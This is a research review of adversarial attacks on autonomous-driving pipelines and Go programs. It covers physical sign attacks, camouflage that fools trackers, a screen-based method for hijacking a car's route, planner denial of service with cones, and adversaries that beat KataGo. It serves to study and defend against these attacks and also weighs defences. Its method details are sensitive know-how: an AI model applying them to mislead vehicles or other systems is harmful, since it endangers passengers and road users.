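Research pipelines are built from published parts, so testing them shows little about cars whose makers keep the design secret. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) was an early test of such a car, and claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier. Its altered speed-limit signs, made without inside knowledge of the target, consistently fooled a production car's recognition system in real driving conditions.

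*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) presents the first large-scale measurement of physical-world adversarial attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some existing attacks worked every time against certain functions of certain systems, but they did not generalise, and overall success rates were much lower than results on academic models had suggested.

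One potential major reason, according to the study, is a feature common in today's commercial systems that it calls spatial memorization. A system with this feature stores a detected sign and its position. A tracker deletes an object after enough missed detections, but a stored sign can remain until the car has passed it. This should affect attacks that hide signs very differently from attacks that add them.

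In an invented example, a sign is readable for 40 frames and the system stores it after one detection. A pattern that hides the sign in 95 per cent of frames must therefore work in all 40, which has a chance of about 13 per cent if the frames are independent. A pattern that makes the system detect a nonexistent sign in only 5 per cent of frames needs to work just once, which has a chance of about 87 per cent under the same assumptions. A system that required several detections before storing a sign would make hiding signs easier and adding false ones harder.

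A hidden stop sign can lead to a collision, whereas a false speed limit may cause needless braking or, if it is higher than the real limit, speeding. A memory that protects well against hidden stop signs could prolong the effect of a false speed limit.

This study offers the best support so far for the second premise, that the knowledge an attacker needs is hard to get. Researchers had designed the attacks without accounting for this memory, and many of the attacks failed. But an unfamiliar detector could also have caused some of the failures, and the study describes the memory as only a potential factor. The study also identified the memory from outside the companies and introduced new success measures that account for it, which others can use to design or assess attacks.

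### A parked car that appears to pull out

A tracker rejects isolated errors but accepts an error that changes smoothly from frame to frame, because real movement looks the same. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) exploits this with a fixed pattern on a vehicle's body. As another car drives past, its angle to the pattern changes, and its detector places the vehicle a little further towards the road in each frame. The tracker treats this drift as movement, the prediction module extends it into the passing car's path, and the planner brakes.

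Ju and colleagues tested the pattern on 220 recorded traffic scenes, using three camera-based detectors and two combinations of tracker, prediction module and planner. On average, the vehicle's reported position shifted by 0.12 metres in the first attacked frame, 0.29 in the second and 0.52 in the third. This last shift moved the predicted path by roughly 3 metres. The planner braked hard, at 3 metres per second squared or more, in 55 per cent of cases with one combination and 62 per cent with the other.

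These figures are for scenes that Ju and colleagues had not used to design the pattern. When they designed and tested a pattern on the same scenes, the average rose to about 76 per cent. The best group reached 87.5 per cent, but it contained only eight scenes.

Ju and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the detector fully but knows nothing about the tracker, the prediction module or the planner. Their method doesn't quite fit this assumption, which would otherwise count against the first premise. They chose the direction and size of the drift by searching for the displacement that most disturbed a planner, so an attacker would need at least a stand-in for the later modules. The similar results for the two combinations suggest that the stand-in would not have to be an exact copy.

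Knowing the detector mattered far more. A pattern designed for one detector shifted the vehicle by between 0.43 and 0.68 metres in the last frame when used on that detector, but by at most 0.13 metres on either of the other two. The attack therefore depended most on knowledge of the learned module, which an attacker would need just as much if the detector worked alone.

The tests also had limits that matter for claims about the whole system. Ju and colleagues added the pattern to recorded images by computer instead of painting it on a real vehicle. Because the images were already recorded, the planner's decision to brake had no effect on the ones that followed. In a closed-loop test, the car's response changes what its cameras record next, and light, early braking might give the detector time to recover.

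### Driving systems that are mostly learned

End-to-end systems have no separate tracker whose rules an attacker must overcome. Most still use a simple conventional controller, which turns the target point or short path from the learned module into steering and speed. If separate tracking and planning rules make attacks harder, these systems should be easier to attack.

The simplest example is *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026), which tested attacks on small research vehicles. In these vehicles, a network uses images of the road to predict a point to steer towards. The paper assumes that the attacker has already broken into the vehicle's software and knows the network completely. Each trial had five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds of attack, with ten trials for each kind of attack.

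Replacing the network's output before it reached the controller changed the steering most, with an average deviation of 0.72 on the steering scale used, and added almost no computation. Altering the camera images with an optimised disturbance gave an average deviation of 0.42. Some of that deviation may have come from delay, because calculating the disturbance on board multiplied the processing time by about 35 and cut the frame rate by more than two thirds. These results agree with the BSI study's view that replacing an output requires little knowledge of the AI once an attacker has access.

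Nguyen and colleagues also projected false lane lines onto the floor, which produced a deviation of 0.27. An attacker using this method needs neither access to the software nor the network's weights, because the network correctly follows lines that someone has put in the wrong place. A tracker would probably not have helped much, since the false lines stayed in view and looked consistent from frame to frame.

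In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) ran closed-loop tests of two larger end-to-end systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA driving simulator. Both combine cameras with other sensors. Interfuser also has a safety controller that applies explicit constraints to the driving commands, which makes it a hybrid pipeline in the sense used here. The attacker could neither query nor inspect the systems. The attacks disturbed only the cameras, by simulating blur from sound waves, coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, or false objects added to the images.

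The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. The blur attack had the clearest effect:

| Frames blurred | Transfuser's score | Interfuser's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Every fourth frame | 18 | 26.1 |
| Every eleventh frame | 36 | 70 |

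When every eleventh frame was blurred, slightly less than two a second, Transfuser had two collisions with other vehicles and scored 36, while Interfuser ran one red light and scored 70. Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller loss to its safety controller. Even without an attack, however, the controller made Interfuser stop unnecessarily so often that it ran out of time after 74 per cent of the route.

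The evidence for that explanation is thin. All the scores come from one 1,130-metre route, and some make little sense as measures of attack strength. Interfuser completed the route perfectly under several kinds of interference, which was better than it did with none. Transfuser scored 100 when strong interference hit every fourth frame and 21.6 when it hit every eleventh. The two systems also differ in more than the safety controller, so comparing them cannot isolate its effect. Continuous blur reduced both systems' scores almost to zero, regardless of the safety controller.

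These attacks caused failures but did not control which failures occurred, which makes them closer to the "brute force" disruption that Müller and colleagues left out of their argument. A targeted attack on an end-to-end system has to make the car produce a particular result. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) attempted this in *Beyond Crash* with JackZebra, a method that aims to lead a car to a destination the attacker chooses while the car continues to drive normally.

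The attacker's vehicle drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim. A screen on its rear shows one of five patterns, each designed to make the victim's network steer by a certain angle. A rear-facing camera films the victim's response, and the system changes the pattern if the victim drifts from the attacker's intended route. In their main tests, Sun and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the network's weights or had a similar model, but did not know the victim's planned route or its outputs while driving.

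Sun and colleagues tested 39 combinations of intended and false routes in CARLA. Two end-to-end systems, SimLingo and TCP, each followed the false route to its end in 34 of them. Longer routes reduced success because the victim kept trying to return to its own route. Across both systems, 25 of 26 attempts succeeded with one junction and 20 of 26 with three. Sun and colleagues attribute most failures to outside factors, including traffic lights that separated the vehicles, roads too narrow for the manoeuvre and simulator crashes. In separate tests, heavy rain and low sun also weakened the patterns.

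The attacker made up for some of what it did not know by watching the victim car. It did not need to predict how the car would replan, because it could see the result and respond. It still had to know a good deal about the network. To test a black-box attack, Sun and colleagues used patterns prepared on one version of TCP against two others. On four routes, the victims covered between 79 and 100 per cent of the false path. However, all three versions used the same type of image-processing network, so these results are weak evidence that the attack would work on a car with an unrelated design.

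It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the patterns. Driving systems may tend to follow a vehicle in front, and the study's six research questions do not include a comparison with a blank screen. The patterns clearly had some effect, since the victim's steering changed in the intended direction after about three quarters of the switches. In a physical test with a model car, patterns on a phone screen turned the steering by an average of 20.5 degrees to the left and 13.1 degrees to the right, compared with 1.4 degrees without a pattern. That car had instructions only to drive straight ahead, so the test showed control over steering but did not involve a planned route.

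None of these studies ran the same attack on a modular system and an end-to-end system in the same scenes, so their success rates cannot show which design is safer. The blur results suggest that a modular system's tracker may protect it from brief errors. If blurring every eleventh frame only made a detector miss objects in those frames, a tracker that dropped an object only after five misses in a row would keep every track. Transfuser has no such rule, and it collided twice. But the camouflage tests show that a tracker offers much less protection against a steady, plausible error. JackZebra's patterns also worked by maintaining a steady influence. An attacker who can produce a steady error like this may gain little if the system has no tracker.

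## Attacks through the planner

Most of the attacks on driving systems described so far misled a network. A planner can also make a bad decision from correct inputs if its rules do not suit the situation. A network alone would not have this weakness, and an attacker who exploits it does not need to fool the network.

### Safety margins that block an empty lane

Driving software keeps a margin between the car and any stationary object. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen et al., 2022) showed that this margin can make a planner treat an empty lane as blocked. In Apollo 5.0, the margin was 0.4 metres and the planner assumed a car 2.11 metres wide. If objects stand just outside both edges of a 2.7-metre lane, the planner subtracts both margins, leaving 1.9 metres, and calculates that the car does not fit, although it would have about 30 centimetres to spare on each side. On a single-lane road, the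 car stops and does not start again. Autoware used a margin of 1.2 metres, so the same could happen on wider roads.

Wan and colleagues call this semantic denial of service. The software keeps running normally, but the car cannot finish its journey. They built a testing tool, PlanFuzz, to find such flaws and ran it on Apollo 3.0 and 5.0 and one version of Autoware.

PlanFuzz starts with a simulated driving scene and a rule about what should not affect the planner's decision, for example that stationary objects entirely off the road should not stop the car. It adds objects at random, moves any that the rule doesn't cover to the nearest place where it does, and runs the planner. It then measures how close the planner came to the wrong decision. In the lane example, one measure is the usable width minus the car's width, which shrinks as an object moves closer even while the planner keeps the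 car driving. PlanFuzz keeps the arrangements that came closest, varies and recombines them, and runs the planner again.

This evolutionary search found nine flaws, seven in both versions of Apollo and two in Autoware. Seven of the nine could leave the car stopped permanently, one could prevent it from ever making a necessary lane change, and one could cause an emergency stop. Wan and colleagues attribute eight of them to overcautious rules or settings and one to a probable programming error. In one case, at a junction with stop signs, Apollo waited for every vehicle and bicycle that had arrived earlier. It counted bicycles parked beside the road as waiting their turn, so the car never moved.

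PlanFuzz gave the planners the true position and size of every object, so none of these flaws depends on a detection error. There is less evidence from real roads. Wan and colleagues manually drove a car past a cardboard box and a bin beside a marked lane, then fed the recorded laser scans to Autoware, which decided to stop in every frame. They showed the full effect on a moving car only in simulation, where the car was still waiting after half an hour.

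PlanFuzz needs the planner's source code to measure how close the planner came to a different decision. Wan and colleagues tested how much this helped by replacing the guided search with random sampling. Starting from scenes in which PlanFuzz had already succeeded, both methods found all nine flaws, taking an average of 46 seconds per flaw with guidance and 208 without. A general-purpose testing program with no information about traffic found none in 24 hours. Reading the code therefore saved a few minutes. It was essential to know which objects a car should ignore, but much of that information is in any driver's handbook.

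An attacker without the code would still need a copy of the planner to run these trials on. If the manufacturer releases neither, the attacker would have to experiment on real cars, which is slow and easy to notice. But once one person has found a successful attack, anyone who hears of it can use it with ordinary objects and a suitable road, without understanding why it works.

### Traffic cones and robotaxis

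In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco put traffic cones on the bonnets of robotaxis run by Waymo and Cruise. The cars stopped until somebody removed the cone. The protesters only needed to have seen that this worked. They did not need to know any margin, threshold or message format, or even which module caused the stop.

Outsiders still cannot be sure that the planner was responsible. The cone may have blocked a sensor, and a rule about faulty sensors may have made the car stop. Wan and colleagues describe an earlier case that points more clearly to planning. Cones that did not block the road held up a Waymo for more than ten minutes, although its display showed that it had recognised its surroundings correctly. The car twice asked a remote operator for help, which made matters worse, and Waymo had to send people to the scene.

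Cones were still in use against robotaxis in 2026. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, relays a Denver Post report about a man who stopped his car in front of Waymos, set cones around them and threw eggs. Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* counts at least 30 egg attacks since the service opened there in September. The man's car also blocked the way, so these incidents do not show what effect the cones would have had alone. A human driver might also have stopped behind him, but could have got out and moved the cones.

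Waymo reportedly responded in Denver by cleaning the cars and taking seven of the incidents to the police. The district attorney's office declined to bring charges because the eggs had done no lasting damage. Neither report mentions a change in how the cars react to cones.

Waymo had good reason to be careful about making its cars readier to ignore cones. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), a passenger said his car went through the cones and then sped up. The change would frustrate pranksters, but it could also send more cars into roadworks.

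Wan and colleagues describe the same difficulty with the flaws they found. Engineers can patch the programming error, but a smaller margin might make the car less safe. The researchers suggest margins that change with speed, since a slow car needs less room, but did not build or test this design.

### Taking options away from a planner

Overcautious rules make a planner reject a plan that would have worked. An attacker can also change the problem so that the good plan no longer exists. Vie, Sheatsley and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Planning*, studied an attacker who removes a few of a planner's available actions, for instance by closing a passage in a maze. The attacker aims to make the plan as costly as possible or to leave no plan at all.

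The obvious way to find the most damaging action to block is to find the best plan, forbid each of its actions in turn and compare the results. For a plan with 10 actions, this takes 11 planner runs. Finding the worst pair takes 91 runs by Vie and colleagues' formula, and the number grows steeply with each action added to the set. They prove that finding the most damaging set is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large problem.

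However, an attacker can do well without the perfect answer. Vie and colleagues apply the obvious method to many small practice problems and record the surroundings of each damaging action, such as the pattern of walls around a passage. They call this pattern a window and store the most common ones in a table. On a larger problem, the algorithm looks for places that match a stored window and removes the corresponding action. One version does this before planning starts. Another predicts the next step while the plan is under way and blocks it if the surroundings match.

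They tested the second version on D\* Lite, a path-finding algorithm that replans when it meets an obstacle, in mazes of 15 by 15 squares. D\* Lite uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide where to search. The share of mazes in which the attack lengthened the route or closed it completely hardly depended on what the attacker knew about the planner:

| What the attacker knew about the planner | One wall added | Two walls added |
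|---|---|---|
| Its distance estimate and its next move | 67% | 83% |
| Its distance estimate only | 58% | 80% |
| Neither | 60% | 83% |

With one wall, the average route grew by only about two and a half steps. Vie and colleagues call the attacker in the last row black-box, but this attacker knew the agent's position, its destination and the walls near it. That information describes the maze, so a manufacturer could not protect it by hiding the planner's code.

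The version that acts in advance was tested with Fast Downward, a general planner on which competition winners have been built. One set of problems came from a simulation of ground traffic at Munich airport, in which aircraft have to reach their gates or take off. Removing one action increased plan cost by an average of 4.7 units, and removing two made every problem tested unsolvable. The attacker did not know how Fast Downward worked and prepared the attack with a much simpler planner.

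The attack did less damage to problems with several independent goals. If two parcels need delivering, blocking one delivery doesn't affect the other. In a set of problems about moving data between servers, the attack sometimes even led to a better plan, because removing an action made Fast Downward search an area it had wrongly skipped.

These results are weaker evidence about rule-based planners than the success rates suggest. If an attacker blocks the only route through a maze, neither a neural network nor a person can get through. Vie and colleagues suspect that vulnerability depends more on the problem than on the planning algorithm. They also removed the actions in software, so the airport result does not show that anyone could close the right sections of taxiway.

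But a false report can have the same effect as a real closure. Vie and colleagues mention the artist Simon Weckert, who walked down an almost empty street with 99 phones. Mapping software classified the phones as a traffic jam and directed nearby drivers elsewhere.

### Constraints that have no solution

Both kinds of attack described so far would also work on a planner with no network attached, but some failures occur only when a network and a solver are joined. In some designs, the network ends in an optimisation layer, which contains a solver. The earlier layers turn the input into a small mathematical problem, and the solver finds the best choice that satisfies the problem's constraints. Developers train all the layers together so that the network learns to produce problems whose solutions are good decisions.

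As an invented example, a car is travelling at 15 metres a second when a sign requires it to slow to 5. The network outputs two constraints on the target speed *s* and the acceleration *a*:

*s = 5*

*s − 5a = 15*

The second gives the car five seconds to change speed. Subtracting the first constraint from the second leaves −5*a* = 10, so *a* is −2 and the car brakes gently.

Now an attacker alters the image of the sign so that the network outputs 0 instead of 5 in front of *a*. The constraints become *s* = 5 and *s* = 15, which no speed can satisfy. The same subtraction leaves 0 × *a* = 10, so the solver divides by zero and returns NaN ("not a number"), the value computers use for an undefined result. Each constraint is an ordinary equation, and the solver works well on problems that have a solution. The failure comes from giving this solver two constraints that contradict each other.

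*Beyond NaN* (Wong, Kinsey and colleagues, AAAI 2023) tested this attack on a network that plans a car's speed. The network received a picture of one of five kinds of traffic sign, along with the car's speed and its distances to the destination and the vehicle ahead. It turned these inputs into constraints, and the solver chose an acceleration and a target speed. The attacker knew all the network's weights but could change only the picture.

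The experiment compared three methods of altering the picture. One was meant to set a whole row or column of the coefficients to zero, much as in the invented example, and it produced NaN for all 30 test pictures. The other two used more sophisticated mathematics and never succeeded in this task. All the changes were digital. Nobody printed an altered sign or used the results to drive a real or simulated car.

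The proposed defence limits the condition number of the coefficients before they reach the solver. This number measures how strongly a small change in the constraints can alter the solution. In the example, it is about 5 before the attack and infinite afterwards. If it exceeds a set maximum, the defence replaces the coefficients with similar ones whose condition number is within the limit. Wong and colleagues tried four maximums, and none of the attacks produced NaN with any of them. Networks trained with the defence also planned speeds better on average than those trained without it, probably because training was more stable.

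A defined answer can still be bad. In the invented example, a maximum of 10 changes the attacked constraints to *s* + 0.1*a* = 5 and *s* − 0.1*a* = 15. The solution is a speed of 10 and an acceleration of −50, or braking at about five times the force of gravity. The signs in front of 0.1*a* depend on an arbitrary choice in the calculation, and the opposite choice would require the car to accelerate just as hard. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the error can be large when the original constraints are close to having no solution, and suggest passing an estimate of the error to the rest of the system.

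A separate limit on acceleration would rule out the absurd answer, but the problem would then have no solution again. *Beyond NaN* (2022), the longer version of the paper, reports that the solver used in the experiments returns a wrong answer without warning when limits contradict each other. In the speed-planning task, 38.6 per cent of outputs broke the constraints, apparently without any attack, even though one constraint ruled out negative speeds. The paper recommends checking whether a solution exists and raising an error if not.

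The system must then respond to the error. Wong and colleagues argue that no fixed default is safe, because the right action on a motorway depends on the traffic around the car. This is a good objection to always braking, but it does not rule out a backup planner that accounts for traffic.

This attack fits the BSI study's first premise better than the other attacks in this section do. The attacker needs to know the network in detail and understand how its output affects the solver. However, the solver is a published software library, so only the details of the network could be kept secret. Wong and colleagues did not test whether an attack prepared on a surrogate model would transfer.

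### Stopping a system and steering it

A defender of hybrid designs could reply that attacks through the planner mostly stop a system and rarely let the attacker control what it does. A car that halts for two cardboard boxes is a nuisance, but the attacker has not made it hit anyone. The BSI study similarly leaves brute-force disruption out of its argument.

The nine flaws in Apollo and Autoware seem to support this reply, but Wan and colleagues designed PlanFuzz to look only for overcautious behaviour, so it could not have found a flaw that made a car drive with too little caution. Their results show that an attacker can easily make a planner stop the car, but not how easily an attacker can control what else the planner does.

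An attacker can also steer a system by taking away its options. One of the Apollo flaws lets a driver following closely stop the car from changing lanes, which forces it onto another route. Weckert's phones sent drivers down other streets. An attacker who can close every route except one decides where the vehicle goes, although Vie and colleagues tested only whether their attacks made plans longer or impossible.

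A stop can be harmful in itself. Barmann's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026) reports on a passenger left helpless and in danger while vandals attacked a Waymo. Many stops at once can block a city's streets. The Independent's *Lyft and Uber drivers protest Waymo robotaxis as California considers further regulations* reports that stalled Waymos obstructed streets in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025, and that the company paused its service. On 4 July 2026 more Waymos stopped in heavy traffic there, and BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026) says clearing them took several hours. Nobody attacked the cars on either occasion, but an attacker who could trigger the same response across a fleet would cause similar disruption.

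The clearest counterexample to the reply comes from Roberts, Malayjerdi and colleagues, in *Analysing Adversarial Threats to Rule-Based Local-Planning Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (2023). They attacked OpenPlanner 2.5, a rule-based planner that a European programme uses in self-driving shuttles. It compares several parallel paths and gives each a cost:

*cost = w₁ × distance from the central path + w₂ × changing path + w₃ × collision risk ahead + w₄ × collision risk at the side + w₅ × poor visibility*

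The weights *w* set the importance of each term, and the vehicle takes the path with the lowest total cost. In a simulator, Roberts and colleagues falsified the vehicle's own reported position while it was overtaking, which changed the costs and could give a worse path the lowest one. They ran 300 trials without an attack and 100 for each size of sideways error.

| Sideways error in reported position | Collision | Emergency braking in the passing lane | Safe overtaking |
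|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 19% | 51.6% |
| Smallest, about 20 to 25 cm | 24% | 34% | 24% |
| Medium | 5% | 81% | 2% |
| Largest, about 1 m | 13% | 74% | 0% |

The smallest error caused the most collisions, about five times as many as normal driving. Larger errors mostly left the vehicle braking in the passing lane, so a test that used only large errors would have made the planner seem much more likely to stop than to crash. Even without an attack, the planner overtook safely only about half the time, so a better planner might react differently. The attacker could raise the chance of a collision but could not control whether one happened in a particular run.

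This attack had much more demanding requirements than the one using a cone. Roberts and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the cost function and has access to the vehicle's internal network, though they note that false satellite positioning signals might achieve something similar from outside. An attacker with that access could change a driving parameter directly, but the researchers argue that engineers would probably notice such a change, whereas a small position error looks like ordinary sensor noise. For an attacker already inside the network, then, knowledge of the planner mainly helped conceal the attack.

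## Attacks on Go programs that combine learning with search

Go programs such as AlphaGo are entangled pipelines, like HyLEAP. Researchers have attacked such programs with far more computing power than anyone has used on HyLEAP, so these attacks are the best available test of the first premise for entangled pipelines.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) divides Go programs into three generations. Programs with hand-written rules reached a medium amateur level, and those based on tree search reached a strong amateur level. AlphaGo and its successors, which combine tree search with a neural network, play better than any human.

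### How the network guides the search

Most of the attacks targeted KataGo, the strongest Go program with public source code at the time. Its network receives a board position and returns a probability for each possible next move, which indicates how promising the move is, and an estimate of the chance of winning. The planner is a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe how it works:

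1. The program starts at the current position and walks down a tree of the positions it has already examined. At each one it follows the move with the highest score.
2. When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it and the network evaluates it.
3. The program includes this evaluation in the average value of every position on the path that led there, then starts another walk.

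Each walk counts as one visit. After a set number of visits, the program normally plays the move it has explored most. The score in the first step is

*score = average value + α × network's probability × √(visits so far) / (1 + visits to this move)*

where *α* is a constant. The second part is a bonus for moves that the network favours and the search has rarely tried. When it is the opponent's turn in the tree, the program subtracts the bonus and follows the lowest score, since the opponent wants the program to lose.

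KataGo's network and search also depend on each other during training. KataGo plays against itself, and the network learns to predict which moves the search will choose and who will win. A better network improves the search, which then produces better examples for the network.

### Why a search can miss an obvious move

Suppose the network gives its favourite move a probability of 90 per cent and gives the only move that saves the game a much lower probability. Suppose also that *α* is 1 and that the search initially values the untried saving move at 0.1 below the favourite, on a scale from 0 to 1. If all other moves are ignored, the formula gives the following results.

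| Network's probability for the saving move | Visits before the search first tries it |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 13 |
| 1% | About 250 |
| 0.1% | About 12,000 |

Trying the move once may not be enough, because the same network evaluates the resulting position. If it misjudges that position too, the search is unlikely to try the move again. The search gets information independent of the network only when it follows a line of play far enough to reach a capture or the end of the game, where the rules of Go determine the result. KataGo's search has no equivalent of HyLEAP's hand-written lower bound.

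Training KataGo against itself can leave the error in place, because both sides have the same blind spot and neither is likely to play the moves that would expose it.

### Stones that should make no difference

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, tested whether search corrects errors that an attacker induces in the network. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that should not matter, in territory that one player had already secured. They required that the stones change the chance of winning by no more than 10 percentage points, as judged by a strong version of KataGo using 800 visits. The attack succeeded if the target program then chose a move that cut its chance of winning by at least 50 points, or if its estimate of that chance was wrong by at least 50 points.

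Without search, adding one or two stones was enough to produce a bad move in 92 to 97 per cent of games, depending on which of four programs was attacked. Lan and colleagues then tested KataGo with search on 19 games. They counted a game as a success if they found at least one position where the attack worked.

| KataGo's visits per move | Bad move, one stone | Bad move, up to two stones | Wrong estimate, up to two stones | Positions tried per game to get a bad move |
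|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 84% | 100% | 100% | 18,347 |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 3,309 |
| 10 | 95% | 100% | 95% | 6,666 |
| 25 | 79% | 100% | 89% | 12,466 |
| 50 | 21% | 68% | 58% | 89,512 |

KataGo was easier to mislead with one stone when it ran a very short search than when it ran none. With 50 visits, the attack succeeded much less often. The attacker had to try almost five times as many positions as without search, and each trial took roughly 50 times as much computation. The paper's abstract gives 58 per cent as the rate of losing moves at 50 visits, but its table gives that figure for wrong estimates and 68 per cent for bad moves, a difference of two games out of only 19.

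The attacker needed to run the target on many positions and see the results, but did not need to have the network's weights or understand how the search used the network's output. The attacker tried positions and used a quick test to discard most of the failures.

Lan and colleagues found that part of the weakness came from the network relying too heavily on the most recent move. When the network was used without search, averaging its outputs for the original and a reordered move history cut the one-stone attack's success rate from 84 to 58 per cent.

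This attack is limited because, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge, they could not steer a real game into the positions they had found. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker who could force KataGo to play particular moves would have easier ways to win.

### Beating KataGo with legal moves

Wang and colleagues removed this limitation by training a rival program, called an adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo in ordinary games. The adversary could only place stones or pass. It had grey-box access, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position but could not access the weights. It ran the network in its own search to predict KataGo's replies.

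The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Lan and colleagues objected that KataGo would have won under the scoring that people normally use. Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had been trained and set up to play by the computer rules.

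With a hand-written rule against passing early, KataGo won all 1,000 test games against the first adversary. But the rule created a new weakness, because in some positions whoever plays next loses stones and should pass instead. Another adversary learned to set up such positions and beat the version with the rule, though it lost to the version without it.

In the main attack, which does not depend on passing, the adversary lures KataGo into building a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent. The estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture, when KataGo can no longer save the ring.

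| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used 600 visits and otherwise played so badly that amateurs could beat it.

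Training this adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on a single graphics processor, or 14 per cent of the computation that Wang and colleagues estimated was used to train KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, later put the share at about 10 per cent because they calculated that training KataGo had taken more computation.

These results support only part of the first premise. Search made the attack harder, but the attacker did not need to work out how the two modules interact. The adversary predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo chose moves directly from its network, without searching. This simplification was wrong in every game where KataGo searched, but the adversary still won most of those games.

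Wang and colleagues also built a version that simulated KataGo's full search. It helped an earlier, weaker adversary, but gave the final one no advantage against KataGo with up to 128 visits, and it was too slow to test properly against deeper searches. But the final adversary had trained in games against KataGo with increasing amounts of search, so it could learn which tactics worked on the whole system without a correct model of how the system chose its moves.

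### Other programs and human attackers

Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low for an attack but surprisingly high for a program that loses to amateurs. The adversary was at a disadvantage because it was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's.

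People adapted the attack much better. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied records of the adversary's games and then played without computer assistance. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

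Other players have since used the same idea against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, a closed-source program made by Tencent. Tseng and colleagues say the attack also works on Golaxy, another closed-source program. They think both closed-source programs probably follow the same design principles as the open ones.

### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences by training new adversaries against each.

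The first defence came from KataGo's developer, David Wu, who from December 2022 started a small share of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. This stopped the original adversary, but after Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further, it won 47 per cent of games against the new version at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then attacked the December 2023 version with two adversaries. One used another form of the ring attack. The other exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating a position.

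Wu added examples of both attacks to the training. By May 2024, the ring adversary's success rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent, and the other adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained an adversary that builds a larger ring, which beat the May version in most games.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a new program with a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might explain why KataGo misjudges large rings. A vision transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly. The new program won two of three games against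 professionals.

| Defence | New attack | Attacker's training computation as a share of the target's | Attacker's wins (target's visits per move) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 6% | 91% (512) |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring | 13% | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 9% | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, from the final round | 26% | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) |
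| Nine rounds of training | Ring, trained separately | 5% | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 467% | 78% (65,536) |

The percentages include the compute used to train any earlier adversary on which the new one was based. That explains most of the 467 per cent, because the transformer program took little compute to train and its attacker started from the original adversary. The attacker's additional training took 409 processor-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer program.

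None of the three defences stopped the ring attack, although an amateur who knows about it can almost always avoid it. Since the transformer program has the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause.

In the nine-round defence, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. Blocking a known attack therefore takes little computation compared with finding one, but a defender who wants to block attacks before anyone uses them must do both.

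Keeping a program's intermediate versions private might make it harder to attack. The adversary from the final round had trained against each intermediate version of KataGo, and it won 42 per cent of games against the nine-round version even at 65,536 visits. The separately trained adversary had no access to the intermediate versions and was almost harmless at 4,096 visits. But it also had much less training, and the larger-ring adversary worked against deep search without training on intermediate versions of its target. Tseng and colleagues found it hard to predict which training runs would succeed.

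Pelrine reproduced several of the new attacks by hand. He used the larger ring to beat the December 2023 version on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. He needed more than 20 attempts to succeed with the ring attack designed for that version, at 512 visits, and he could not make the two-stone gift work at 256 visits or more.

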